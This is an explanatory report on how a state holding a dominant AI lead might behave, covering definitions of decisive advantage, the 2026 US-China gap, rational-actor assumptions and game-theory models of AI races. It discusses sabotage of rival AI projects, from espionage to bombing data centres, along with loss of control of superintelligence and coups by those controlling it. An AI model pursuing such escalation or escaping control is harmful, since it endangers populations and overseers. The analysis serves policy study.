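# How governments would behave with a dominant AI capability, and how to model their decisions

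## What a dominant AI capability is, and who would hold it

A dominant AI capability is a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) large enough to let a state coerce or defeat rivals who could otherwise resist, whether temporarily or permanently. There is no public evidence that any state has one, but governments, AI companies and strategists plan around the possibility. Much of what they write concerns what such a lead would allow a state to do, which is a different question from how a government would actually behave. No government has been in that position, so the evidence about how one would behave is indirect. It comes from theories of how states decide, the record of states that held earlier dominant weapons, experiments and exercises, and what governments have done with AI so far.

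### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in all cognitive tasks, though authors set the threshold differently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "superintelligence" for systems that surpass the brightest human minds in every domain, or even humanity's combined intelligence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* requires only superiority in the domains that matter strategically.

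Both terms describe a system, whereas dominance is a relation between states, so a state could build superintelligence without dominating any other. Delaney points out that the United States would not become supreme by reaching superintelligence a week before China, because supremacy depends on the gap between them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that very advanced AI might be decisive against a rival that still uses today's systems, but not against one that is slightly behind.

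The strongest term in the literature is *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means technological and other advantages large enough for their owner "to achieve complete world domination", as Mateusz quotes him in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as enough depends on the period, since a technology that could have allowed its owner to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

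Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how long the advantage must last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) uses a stricter definition from forthcoming work by Coates. Under that definition, the state must be able to get the outcomes it prefers through every lever of power, and to keep that position indefinitely. A state that could subdue every rival this year, but would lose that ability once they caught up, arguably meets Bostrom's definition but not Coates's. From here on, this report uses "decisive" in the stricter sense, and "dominant capability" to include lesser and temporary leads as well.

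In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale says an actor has such an advantage only if it has the ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues developing its own. Pimpale argues that a weapon a government would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly be decisive. There is some sense in that, but the definition then assumes part of what we need to find out, which is what a government with the ability would choose to do. It is better to treat ability, will and cost separately. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which leaves a negligible chance of failure, from an "overwhelming" one, which also brings success at negligible cost. A government could be certain of winning and still decide not to act because of the lost trade or a small remaining risk to its cities.

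A state can be far ahead of its rivals in everything else and still be open to destruction by their nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore divides possible AI-enabled "superweapons" by whether they would remove an adversary's nuclear deterrent. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while their deterrent still worked. It could come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices, or next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrent, for example through sensors that expose submarines throughout the ocean, AI that can locate every mobile missile launcher, or defences that stop a retaliatory strike.

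Researchers disagree about whether AI could deliver such a monopoly. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead might, while Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, finds it almost impossible to imagine rational policymakers attempting a disarming strike. A government with subnuclear dominance could press a non-nuclear state very hard, but would have good reason to leave the core interests of a nuclear-armed rival alone unless it gained a strategic monopoly.

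### Four distinctions

People discussing AI dominance often conflate a real advantage with a perceived one, a brief lead with a lasting one, having a capability with turning it into power, and a company's lead with a government's control of it.

Rivals respond to the capability they believe a state has or could gain, even if they are wrong. Patell and Guest accept that a decisive advantage may turn out to be technically impossible, but warn that an adversary convinced it is possible might still take extreme preventive action. Such a mistake could persist for a long time. In 1949, filter papers on American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test, and doubters still wanted corroboration. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that an equivalent signal is unlikely for superintelligence, because neither side is likely to have intelligence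 good enough to tell when the other has crossed the threshold, and recognition may come slowly. The leading state can also misjudge its own position. The second Trump administration's National Security Strategy, quoted in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, declares that AI "will decide the future of military power", and a government that believes this may mistake an ordinary lead for a commanding one. Below, a *holder* is a state that has the dominant capability or believes it does.

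How long a lead lasts depends heavily on whether AI can speed up AI research. In the argument for dominance that Amadori and colleagues set out, progress compounds once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, so the gap between the leader and everyone else grows and even a small head start becomes insurmountable. But the lead may not last, because a rival could steal the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) or be going through the same acceleration one step behind. Pimpale expects the present kind of AI to take months or years, rather than hours, to get from human level to far beyond it, which leaves time for several projects to advance together.

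How long a lead is expected to last also changes incentives. Patell and Guest observe that a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. By Pimpale's reasoning, a holder that wants to dominate and expects rivals to catch up has a strong incentive to use the first workable means of doing so before it loses the chance.

Superior technology has often failed to produce the political result that its owner wanted. Weisiger notes that the United States did not lack military capacity in Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not impose the form of government it preferred. Between well-matched armies, even a military advantage is hard to keep. In Ukraine, each advance in drones has been met with jamming and netting, and firepower is so heavy that any system that gives one side an edge needs constant replacement, so the rate of resupply limits what planning can achieve. Weisiger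 doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would win everyday international disputes. Amadori and colleagues record the reply of those who expect dominance, which is that sufficiently advanced AI would also automate key industries, so production would no longer be a constraint. This reply is coherent, but it means dominance would come only after an industrial build-up that rivals might notice.

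Finally, a handful of firms lead in AI, though most accounts name a country as the leader. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares roughly $3.3 billion of US government spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024, and adds that the leading laboratories understand the technology better than regulators do. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, showed that the presence of a capability on American soil does not settle whether the US government can use it, or on what terms.

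Patell and Guest think this matters less than it might seem, because the government can buy what it needs, it may draw closer to the companies, and adversaries may assume close links whether or not they exist. They cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated the work of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at Go, as an extension of American state power. In China, Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in command, although its interests and those of the technology firms do not always overlap.

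### A test case: six months ahead in finding software flaws

Suppose a state's companies have a system for finding software flaws that is six months ahead of any foreign rival's. Defenders can use it to repair the flaws, but attackers can also use it to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of someone else's machine.

This case is close to reality. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests foreign and domestic models, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese model with American ones on ExploitBench. This test scores how powerful an exploit a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent.

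The state in the example has no decisive advantage under either definition, because breaking into computers does not by itself disarm anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues class even a devastating cyberweapon as subnuclear, and a tool that finds flaws is only one part of such a weapon. Weisiger observes that no cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society, although Russia has had every incentive to try in Ukraine. Weisiger adds that AI would have no reliable way to cross an air gap, the physical separation of a critical system from outside networks.

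A foreign defence ministry that reads the ExploitBench scores learns that the American model is more than twice as good at one step of an attack, on one piece of software, with the flaw supplied in advance. The scores don't show what the model could do against a power grid or a military network, so the ministry's planners may well assume the worst.

The six months are also hard to interpret. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and CAISI judged its cyber skills similar to those of a US model from February. The follower had reached the leader's old position in four months, though the leader had advanced further by then. Z.ai published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. A software flaw stays useful to an attacker until someone fixes it, so an intelligence service could gain access to systems during the lead and use that access afterwards. Defenders could equally spend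 the six months fixing flaws.

The tool would be awkward to use for coercion. Pimpale separates public capabilities, which work as threats because everyone can know about them, from covert ones, which stop working once the target finds out. Access through an undisclosed flaw is covert. If a government names the system it can enter, the owner may find the flaw and fix it. The tool is therefore better suited to espionage and surprise attack than to open demands. The government also may not have the tool. The company might sell it to defenders or refuse offensive work, and ministers would then need a better offer or a legal power to compel the company. On these facts, the state has a real but temporary advantage in one field, which is not a dominant capability even if a nervous rival thinks it is.

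### The American lead in late 2026

The United States is the most likely holder, and China is its nearest rival. In November 2026, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories led by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) also put the possible upper end at nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Government tests from earlier in the year are consistent with these estimates. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model tested in April, about eight months behind the frontier, and found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a US model released six months before it. The US lead in computing power is larger. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity. Segal's figures for May 2025 imply a factor of five, with the United States holding about 75 per cent of the world's performance in clusters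 of AI chips and China 15 per cent.

Other measures suggest near parity. In *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, Wilkins quotes Stanford University's annual AI report, which has the top US model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences between models' answers. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in October at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index later that month. Franzen expected it to take first place among models with published weights.

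These numbers conflict less than they appear to. A percentage compares scores on a given day, while a lag in months measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The same six-month lag can be a gap of a few points on a test that most good models nearly pass and a very large gap on a hard one. In July the British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on Moonshot's previous model. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the model's overall score as 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 for top US models. That comparison is more useful for judging dominance than users' preferences among answers, though it comes from one side of the rivalry, as China Daily's figure comes from the other.

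Nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington and got no clear answer, except that policy seemed to imply the larger the better. Qian also found that people kept talking about China catching up throughout a year in which evaluations consistently showed its models were behind.

A lead of six to nine months in released models is far from a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz observed in early 2025 that the United States lacked even the superiority over China that it had in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where it still failed to win, and later measurements do not show that it has since gained it. Laboratories may hold stronger systems than those they release, so outsiders can say only that no state is known to have a decisive strategic advantage.

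## The assumption that leaders will be careful and rational

Predicting how a holder would behave requires assumptions about how governments make decisions. Most strategists start from a *rational-actor model*, which treats a state as a single decision-maker with stable aims that weighs costs, benefits and probabilities. Many also assume that leaders are well informed, wary of catastrophe and able to get their decisions carried out. Together, the model and these further assumptions make up the *careful-leadership assumption*. Writers often base their advice on it but seldom defend it at length.

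### Five premises

The assumption is easier to test in parts:

1. The state acts as one. Its conduct follows from a single set of preferences, rather than from a struggle between ministries, parties and companies.
2. Its leaders know what they have. They can tell a decisive lead from an ordinary one, and they know roughly what their AI will do when they use it.
3. Their aims are stable. What they want before they gain the advantage is what they and their successors will want afterwards.
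4. They weigh catastrophic risk soundly. They take small chances of enormous losses seriously, including losses that fall on other people.
5. Officials, soldiers, companies and the AI systems themselves carry out their orders.

A government can meet some of these conditions but not others. A cautious president with good information may still have an intelligence service that uses a new tool without asking, and a united cabinet can misjudge what its AI can do.

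A government can also be rational in the economist's sense without being careful. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a hypothetical American government that is about to build superintelligence. It estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system, which would threaten human survival. It also estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if America holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as an uncontrolled AI. It therefore builds, because that seems the smaller risk. The reasoning is sound, but the government has gambled with everyone's lives to reduce a danger to its own state. Anyone who expects leaders to be careful with a dominant AI has to assume that they consider human extinction worse than national defeat, which the rational-actor model doesn't require.

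### Who relies on which premise

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a democratic lead in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Katzke and Futerman quote his prediction that the states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and his hope that Americans can "rely on the wisdom of the Framers" to preserve a plurality of values. That hope depends on the government's aims staying stable, because the constitution would have to keep restraining a government with a weapon no domestic opponent could match. It also depends on the state remaining a single actor. Katzke and Futerman object that whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of the country. A coup would become much easier, and democracy would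 depend on "the goodwill and competence of the few actors that control ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain "robust military superiority". In a passage quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, he says the coalition would offer the benefits of AI to "a wider and wider group of countries" in exchange for their support. The offer has value only if the coalition still wants to share once it no longer needs their support to get what it wants.

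The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), extends the premises to the holder's rivals. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. A state that tries to build superintelligence alone threatens the survival of other states, whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so rivals have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could start with espionage and covert tampering, go on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb data centres or threaten other targets. If every government expects this, none will try to build superintelligence alone.

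For that to work, rivals must notice the project and judge correctly that it is dangerous. Their agencies must damage it without starting a wider war, and the target's leaders must back down rather than hit back. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge these demands, advising governments to "preserve rational decision-making" and writing that destabilising AI capabilities must "be restricted to rational actors". They recommend a clearly communicated ladder of escalation, so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage, and controls on chip smuggling, to keep rogue regimes and extremists from acquiring such capabilities. These measures address misunderstandings and outsiders but do little about a great power whose own leaders are reckless.

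Yet *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. It compares this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. MAIM depends on these same governments being prudent. Both claims can be true if leaders discount a speculative loss of control but are deterred by near-certain sabotage. But the sabotage may not look certain. Delaney points out that no single moment marks a project as intolerable, and that Washington might take a Chinese threat for a bluff because Beijing has issued many "final warnings" before.

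Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats China and the United States as unified actors. Delaney argues that this simplification fits China fairly well but fits the United States less well, since private companies make many of the key decisions there, though attacks on data centres would draw the government in. Delaney also advises analysts to "model China as a competent actor" with good spies and analysts, but adds that spies can report what a laboratory is doing, while the effects of an unprecedented technology are much harder to predict. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

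Delaney expresses these doubts as probabilities. He gives about 70 per cent to China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States built superintelligence alone, 60 per cent to China then sabotaging American AI enough to delay it by six months, and 60 per cent to the United States then backing down. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25 per cent chance that MAIM operates as described. Part of the remaining 75 per cent reflects doubts about leaders, since sabotage may be psychologically and institutionally hard to begin, and hawks in Washington may win the argument because retreat looks weak. Estimating these probabilities is better than leaving the assumption unstated. However, multiplying them treats the steps as largely independent, and a single crisis could affect several at once. A war over Taiwan would make Chinese sabotage more likely, as Delaney says, and might well make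 an American retreat less likely.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory makes the assumption more precise. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the research organisation RAND, model two countries choosing how fast to develop AGI. Each picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk, and neither knows the other's choice. The country that gets there first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below a half, to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, uncontrolled AI or war between great powers.

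Abraham and colleagues leave these quantities as letters. For illustration, let *A* be 100, *B* 20, *x* one quarter and *c* 10. The expected payoffs, with Country 1's first, are then:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If Country 2 keeps to the baseline, Country 1 gets 70 by accelerating and 60 by holding back. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 50 by accelerating and 30 by holding back. Accelerating is better either way, and the same is true for Country 2, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues show that it arises whenever

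(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the expected gain from accelerating while the other country doesn't, before subtracting the cost. In the example it is 20, which is more than 10.

Now suppose *c* is 30. Mutual restraint still gives each country 60, but a country that accelerates alone gets only 50. If both accelerate, they get 30 each, and a country that holds back while the other accelerates gets 10. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, but acceleration is still the best reply to acceleration, because a country whose rival accelerates loses *c* whatever it does. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

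A player in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't need to judge the rival's character, because accelerating is best whatever the rival does. But the model does assume that each government can set the pace for its own companies, and that both have the same information and the same view of benefits and risks. The shared view matters a great deal, because one government's low estimate of the danger is enough to start the race. If Washington puts *c* at 10 while Beijing puts it at 30, Washington will accelerate whatever Beijing does. Beijing, if it understands this, will accelerate too, because 30 is better than 10.

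The model also comes in a version with many rounds, where *p* is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

Here *C* is what a country earns in each round from ordinary AI progress when both are restrained, and *F* is what it earns if it accelerates alone. With the numbers in the table, the second bracket is 10. Restraint must then earn a country only about 1.1 more per round than acceleration if *p* is 0.9, but 10 more if *p* is 0.5. Governments that think AGI is close therefore have less reason to hold back.

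A threat can also sustain restraint. In what game theorists call a grim trigger strategy, both countries hold back until one breaks the agreement, and then both accelerate permanently. This requires each side to detect cheating and to keep stable aims over a long period, because a later government would have to carry out a punishment that an earlier one promised.

A second RAND model gives a less hopeful account of repeated play. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single round between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes shared risks that accumulate,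 such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repetition can sustain restraint if the interim rewards are good enough. Both papers model states as calculating, so the disagreement presumably comes from the moves and payoffs each paper includes.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue against the claim that the United States should race to build superintelligence. Supporters of racing assume that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are reasonably rational, understand what is at stake and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman "assume (but do not argue for)" both ideas. They call the result an internal critique, meaning that it starts from an opponent's premises and shows that these lead to a conclusion the opponent doesn't want. The paper is therefore not evidence that governments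 are rational.

On these premises, a race is likely to provoke war. If superintelligence would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, and the rival knows this, it has reason to attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid war. The rival might not have grasped the importance of superintelligence, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for anything so large. Or the rival might think it can win, which implies a contest so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

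The same premises make loss of control more likely. A system that could overwhelm every other military, including those with advanced AI of their own, would probably have to improve extremely fast. Methods of control would then have the least time to keep up. Add the danger of a domestic takeover, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather have no superintelligence at all than a race to build it. They describe this as a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game, and illustrate it with these payoffs:

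| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The American payoff comes first here. The original table makes sense only if the column player's payoff comes first. In the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, it describes a game in which holding back is always best.

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. The two stable outcomes are that both sides hold back or both race, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Let *q* be the probability that China holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*q* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better whenever *q* is more than one ninth, or about 11 per cent. That would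 require very little trust, and Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation.

In their earlier example, however, the American government faces a 10 per cent danger if it builds superintelligence, so it would hold back only if it was more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman could fairly reply that the example counts only loss of control, and that adding war and domestic takeover makes building more dangerous and lowers the confidence needed. But satellite photographs could support an agreement that needs only 11 per cent confidence, while one that needs 90 per cent might require inspectors in every large data centre, and the confidence needed depends on payoffs that are guesses.

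The trust dilemma is a more hopeful model than the prisoner's dilemma, but it depends more on leaders being careful. Cooperation requires each side to be prudent and to believe that the other is too. Katzke and Futerman even say that two states could establish trust simply by showing that they were reliably rational. If so, a careful government that doubts its rival's good sense has a reason to race, even if the doubt is mistaken.

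The paper shows that if superintelligence would be decisive, and if states are rational, informed and concerned above all with survival, then racing defeats its own purpose and mutual restraint is a stable alternative. This doesn't mean governments would reach that alternative, and Katzke and Futerman themselves think political will is a bigger obstacle than verification. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr also favours mutual restraint over threats of preventive war, and combines it with assurance and resilience. Resilience seems the safest of these if leaders may not be careful, since a state can prepare to withstand an attack without trusting anyone.

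### An inheritance from nuclear strategy

Strategists left the leader's character out of their models long before anyone applied those models to AI. Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, traces the practice to the early Cold War, when authority over nuclear strategy passed from experienced commanders to consultants trained in abstract decision theory. The game theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 required only that a player have consistent preferences. Such a player can rank trips to London, Singapore and Cairo, and choose between Singapore for certain and a lottery ticket with a 20 per cent chance of London and an 80 per cent chance of Cairo. A suitably programmed computer would meet this requirement as well as a person.

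In Amadae's account, this was much of the attraction, because analysts could recommend terrible choices without having to consider emotion, context or moral judgement. Amadae quotes the historian Paul Erickson and his co-authors, who wrote that an algorithmic idea of rationality avoided the trouble of dealing with decision-makers who had "personalities, histories, and prejudices". Analysts sometimes came to treat this simplification as a description of real governments. In 1977 Jack Snyder, then an analyst at RAND, identified the American national security state as a quintessential rational actor.

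Amadae's chapter describes two strategists who shared a method but recommended opposite policies, much as the two RAND papers disagree about repetition. Thomas Schelling used the prisoner's dilemma to defend mutual assured destruction, while Herman Kahn used rational-choice principles to plan for fighting a nuclear war. This history makes Amadae's other argument, that game theory favours preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, less convincing. A narrower but still serious criticism is that the mathematics makes the conclusions seem more rigorous than the inputs may justify.

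Writers on AGI borrowed the method along with the nuclear analogy. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. Root proposes to do for AGI what game theory did for nuclear weapons, and MAIM takes its name and structure from mutual assured destruction. Borrowing the method is reasonable, but nuclear strategists at least knew what their weapon did. Analysts of superintelligence have to guess what the weapon would do as well as how the people controlling it would behave.

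Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral", which is true of the algebra. But whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on the size of *c* and on how much being first is worth. Neither country's leader has published a figure for either, so the analyst has to choose the values and attribute them to a government. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their list of limitations. They note that countries may hold private information, interpret the same evidence differently, move at different times, or be able to push the risks on to others, and that government decisions depend on more than simple payoffs. Graham Allison's models of government, which cover organisational routines and bargaining among officials, start from that last point.

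Most of these criticisms concern states that are still racing. A rare exception is Katzke and Futerman's warning about the few people who would control a superintelligence, which applies directly to a state that has won. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, considers governments that wrongly believe they have a commanding advantage. He argues that the real security problems of AI have more to do with "normal organizations and politics" than with superintelligence. He expects overoptimism about what automated systems can do, resulting miscalculations, and "long bloody wars that AI fails to win". He also argues that AI can speed up observation and action in war, but that humans still have to make the judgements about goals and values.

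Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, or even by 2041, at approximately zero. Many researchers would disagree strongly, but his point about organisations doesn't depend on that forecast. If he is wrong and a state does gain a dominant capability, the same ministries and general staffs will decide what to do with it. He lists dangers without measuring how often they occur, so his list is a reason to test the premises but doesn't show that they are false.

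### Why analysts keep using rational models

Rational models can show when better leaders wouldn't help. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both governments are united, well informed and consistent, and they still race. Equally rational leaders who valued the outcomes in the same way would race too. Penalizing acceleration or reducing the advantage of being first would help. An analyst who blamed every arms race on vanity or stupidity would miss this. Bargaining theory has the same strength, since it explains why states may go to war even when both would lose by fighting.

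The models are also useful as baselines. An analyst who knows what a careful government would do can drop one assumption at a time and see whether the advice changes. The tradition has also paid more attention to the problem than Amadae suggests. Abraham and colleagues refer readers to Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) for cases where players may not be rational, and by the 1960s RAND's own staff had lost their early hope of a science of warfare.

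Another defence is that outsiders often call a government irrational when they have misunderstood what it wants. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises a document that expects China's leaders to change course once they appreciate the importance of superintelligence. Friedman replies that they might fully understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control. Delaney similarly allows that US leaders may accept a risk of war that looks reckless to others if they want dominance as well as security.

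This is a good reason to hesitate before calling a government irrational, but the argument can be taken too far. Almost any decision looks rational if the analyst chooses the government's aims after seeing it. For example, the analyst can explain an attack by a desire for dominance and restraint by a desire for security. To predict anything, the analyst has to state the aims beforehand and say what conduct would be evidence against them. The argument also doesn't support the assumption that leaders will be careful, because a government with unfamiliar aims may pursue them rationally at enormous risk to everyone else.

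Finally, competition may push governments to behave more like the model over time, even if no individual in them does, because states that misjudge their rivals lose wars, territory and influence, and their leaders may lose office. This is partly right, but large organisations can make poor decisions for many years before they suffer for them, and the states that last are sometimes just the ones that could survive more mistakes. The argument is weakest for a holder, because a state far ahead of every rival faces no opponent able to make it suffer for a bad decision while the lead lasts. Competition is more likely to keep leaders careful while the lead is still small.

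## What a calculating government would do with the advantage

Suppose that all five premises hold, so that the holder is united, well informed, steady in its aims, wary of catastrophe and obeyed. Such a government has six broad options:

1. It can attack, using force to disarm or conquer a rival while the advantage lasts.
2. It can coerce, by threatening force (or letting others infer the threat) and collecting concessions.
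3. It can sabotage rivals' AI programmes so that they don't catch up.
4. It can outgrow its rivals, by putting AI to work in its own economy and laboratories.
5. It can share the technology or its proceeds, usually in return for something.
6. It can hold back, which means adopting a policy of restraint: it does not threaten the survival of other states, although it could.

These options overlap. Coercion works only if the other side believes an attack could follow, but a government can outgrow other countries without threatening them. The best mix depends mainly on how damaging a war would be and how quickly the lead will shrink.

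### Why superiority alone does not lead to war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose lives and money in a war. Both would therefore have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war produces. To explain a war between rational states, one has to say what stopped them from making that agreement.

Fearon illustrates this with two states that can either divide $100 or fight over it. War costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. It is therefore worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30 to war. If one state instead has a 90 per cent chance of winning, war is worth $70 to that state and minus $10 to the other, so the stronger state can ask for $70 or more and expect to get it. More generally, suppose the states are dividing something worth 1, state A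 wins a war with probability *p*, and war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. Both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

A large advantage therefore gives a government reason to demand more and its rival reason to concede. As long as bargaining works, the stronger government does better by coercing its rival than by attacking it.

Bargaining can fail because each state knows its own strength and determination better than its rival does, and has reason to hide or exaggerate them. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan was too weak to attack. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances of winning at about even. Japan couldn't convince the Russians without explaining how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder. A holder with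 covert access to a rival's networks could be in the same position, and the rival may refuse demands that it would accept if it knew the truth. The two governments could then go to war even though both were rational and each understood its own forces perfectly.

Bargaining can also fail because of a *commitment problem*, which arises when a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise it will later have reason to break. This is the more serious danger for a government that expects its lead to shrink.

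### When a closing lead makes war rational

A *preventive attack* is one made now because the attacker expects the balance of power to shift against it later. Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whereas the usual explanation is that it fears being attacked then. In 1914 German leaders ran a serious risk of a general war partly because Russian military power was growing. Russia had reason to promise that it would not push too hard in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, Austria would have to give way and Russia would be tempted to take advantage. Nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was hardly worth making. Fearon claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

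Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, states the condition more exactly. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is whatever remains of the total after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting. Take a long rivalry in which war would destroy a fraction *d* of everything at stake and the rising state's chance of victory is about to jump by *D*. If the declining state cares about the future nearly as much as the present, it attacks when

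*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

A lead that erodes slowly is much safer for everyone than one about to vanish. A holder whose chance of victory was about to fall from 90 to 50 per cent would have a *D* of 0.4, and would attack if war destroyed less than about 29 per cent of what was at stake. If the same decline came in steps of five percentage points, the holder would be tempted to attack at each step only if war destroyed less than about 5 per cent.

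World dominance may also look like a prize that two states cannot divide. Fearon lists indivisible prizes as a third possible cause of war, though he thinks them rare. Powell shows that the problem is again commitment. The two states could avoid the losses of war by drawing lots for the prize, with the same odds as a war, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

A commitment problem can arise even without a long-term shift in power, if striking first improves a state's odds of winning enough. Suppose a holder would win 90 per cent of the time if it attacked first and 60 per cent if it waited to be attacked, a difference of 30 percentage points. If the two sides' combined losses from war would be worth less than 30 per cent of what is in dispute, no peaceful division is safe, because at least one side would gain by attacking without warning. Fearon doubts that this has often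 caused wars by itself, since even in 1914 leaders with extreme views about the value of striking first didn't reason this way. He thinks it more often narrows the range of workable deals and makes other problems harder to solve.

### A two-period example

This invented example is much simpler than Powell's model. A holder and a rival divide a prize worth 1 in this period and another worth 1 in the next. If they fight now, the winner keeps both prizes. The holder would win a war with probability 0.9 now but only 0.5 next period, because the rival is catching up. A war reduces each side's total payoff by *k*. In peacetime the holder proposes how to divide each prize, and the rival either accepts or fights.

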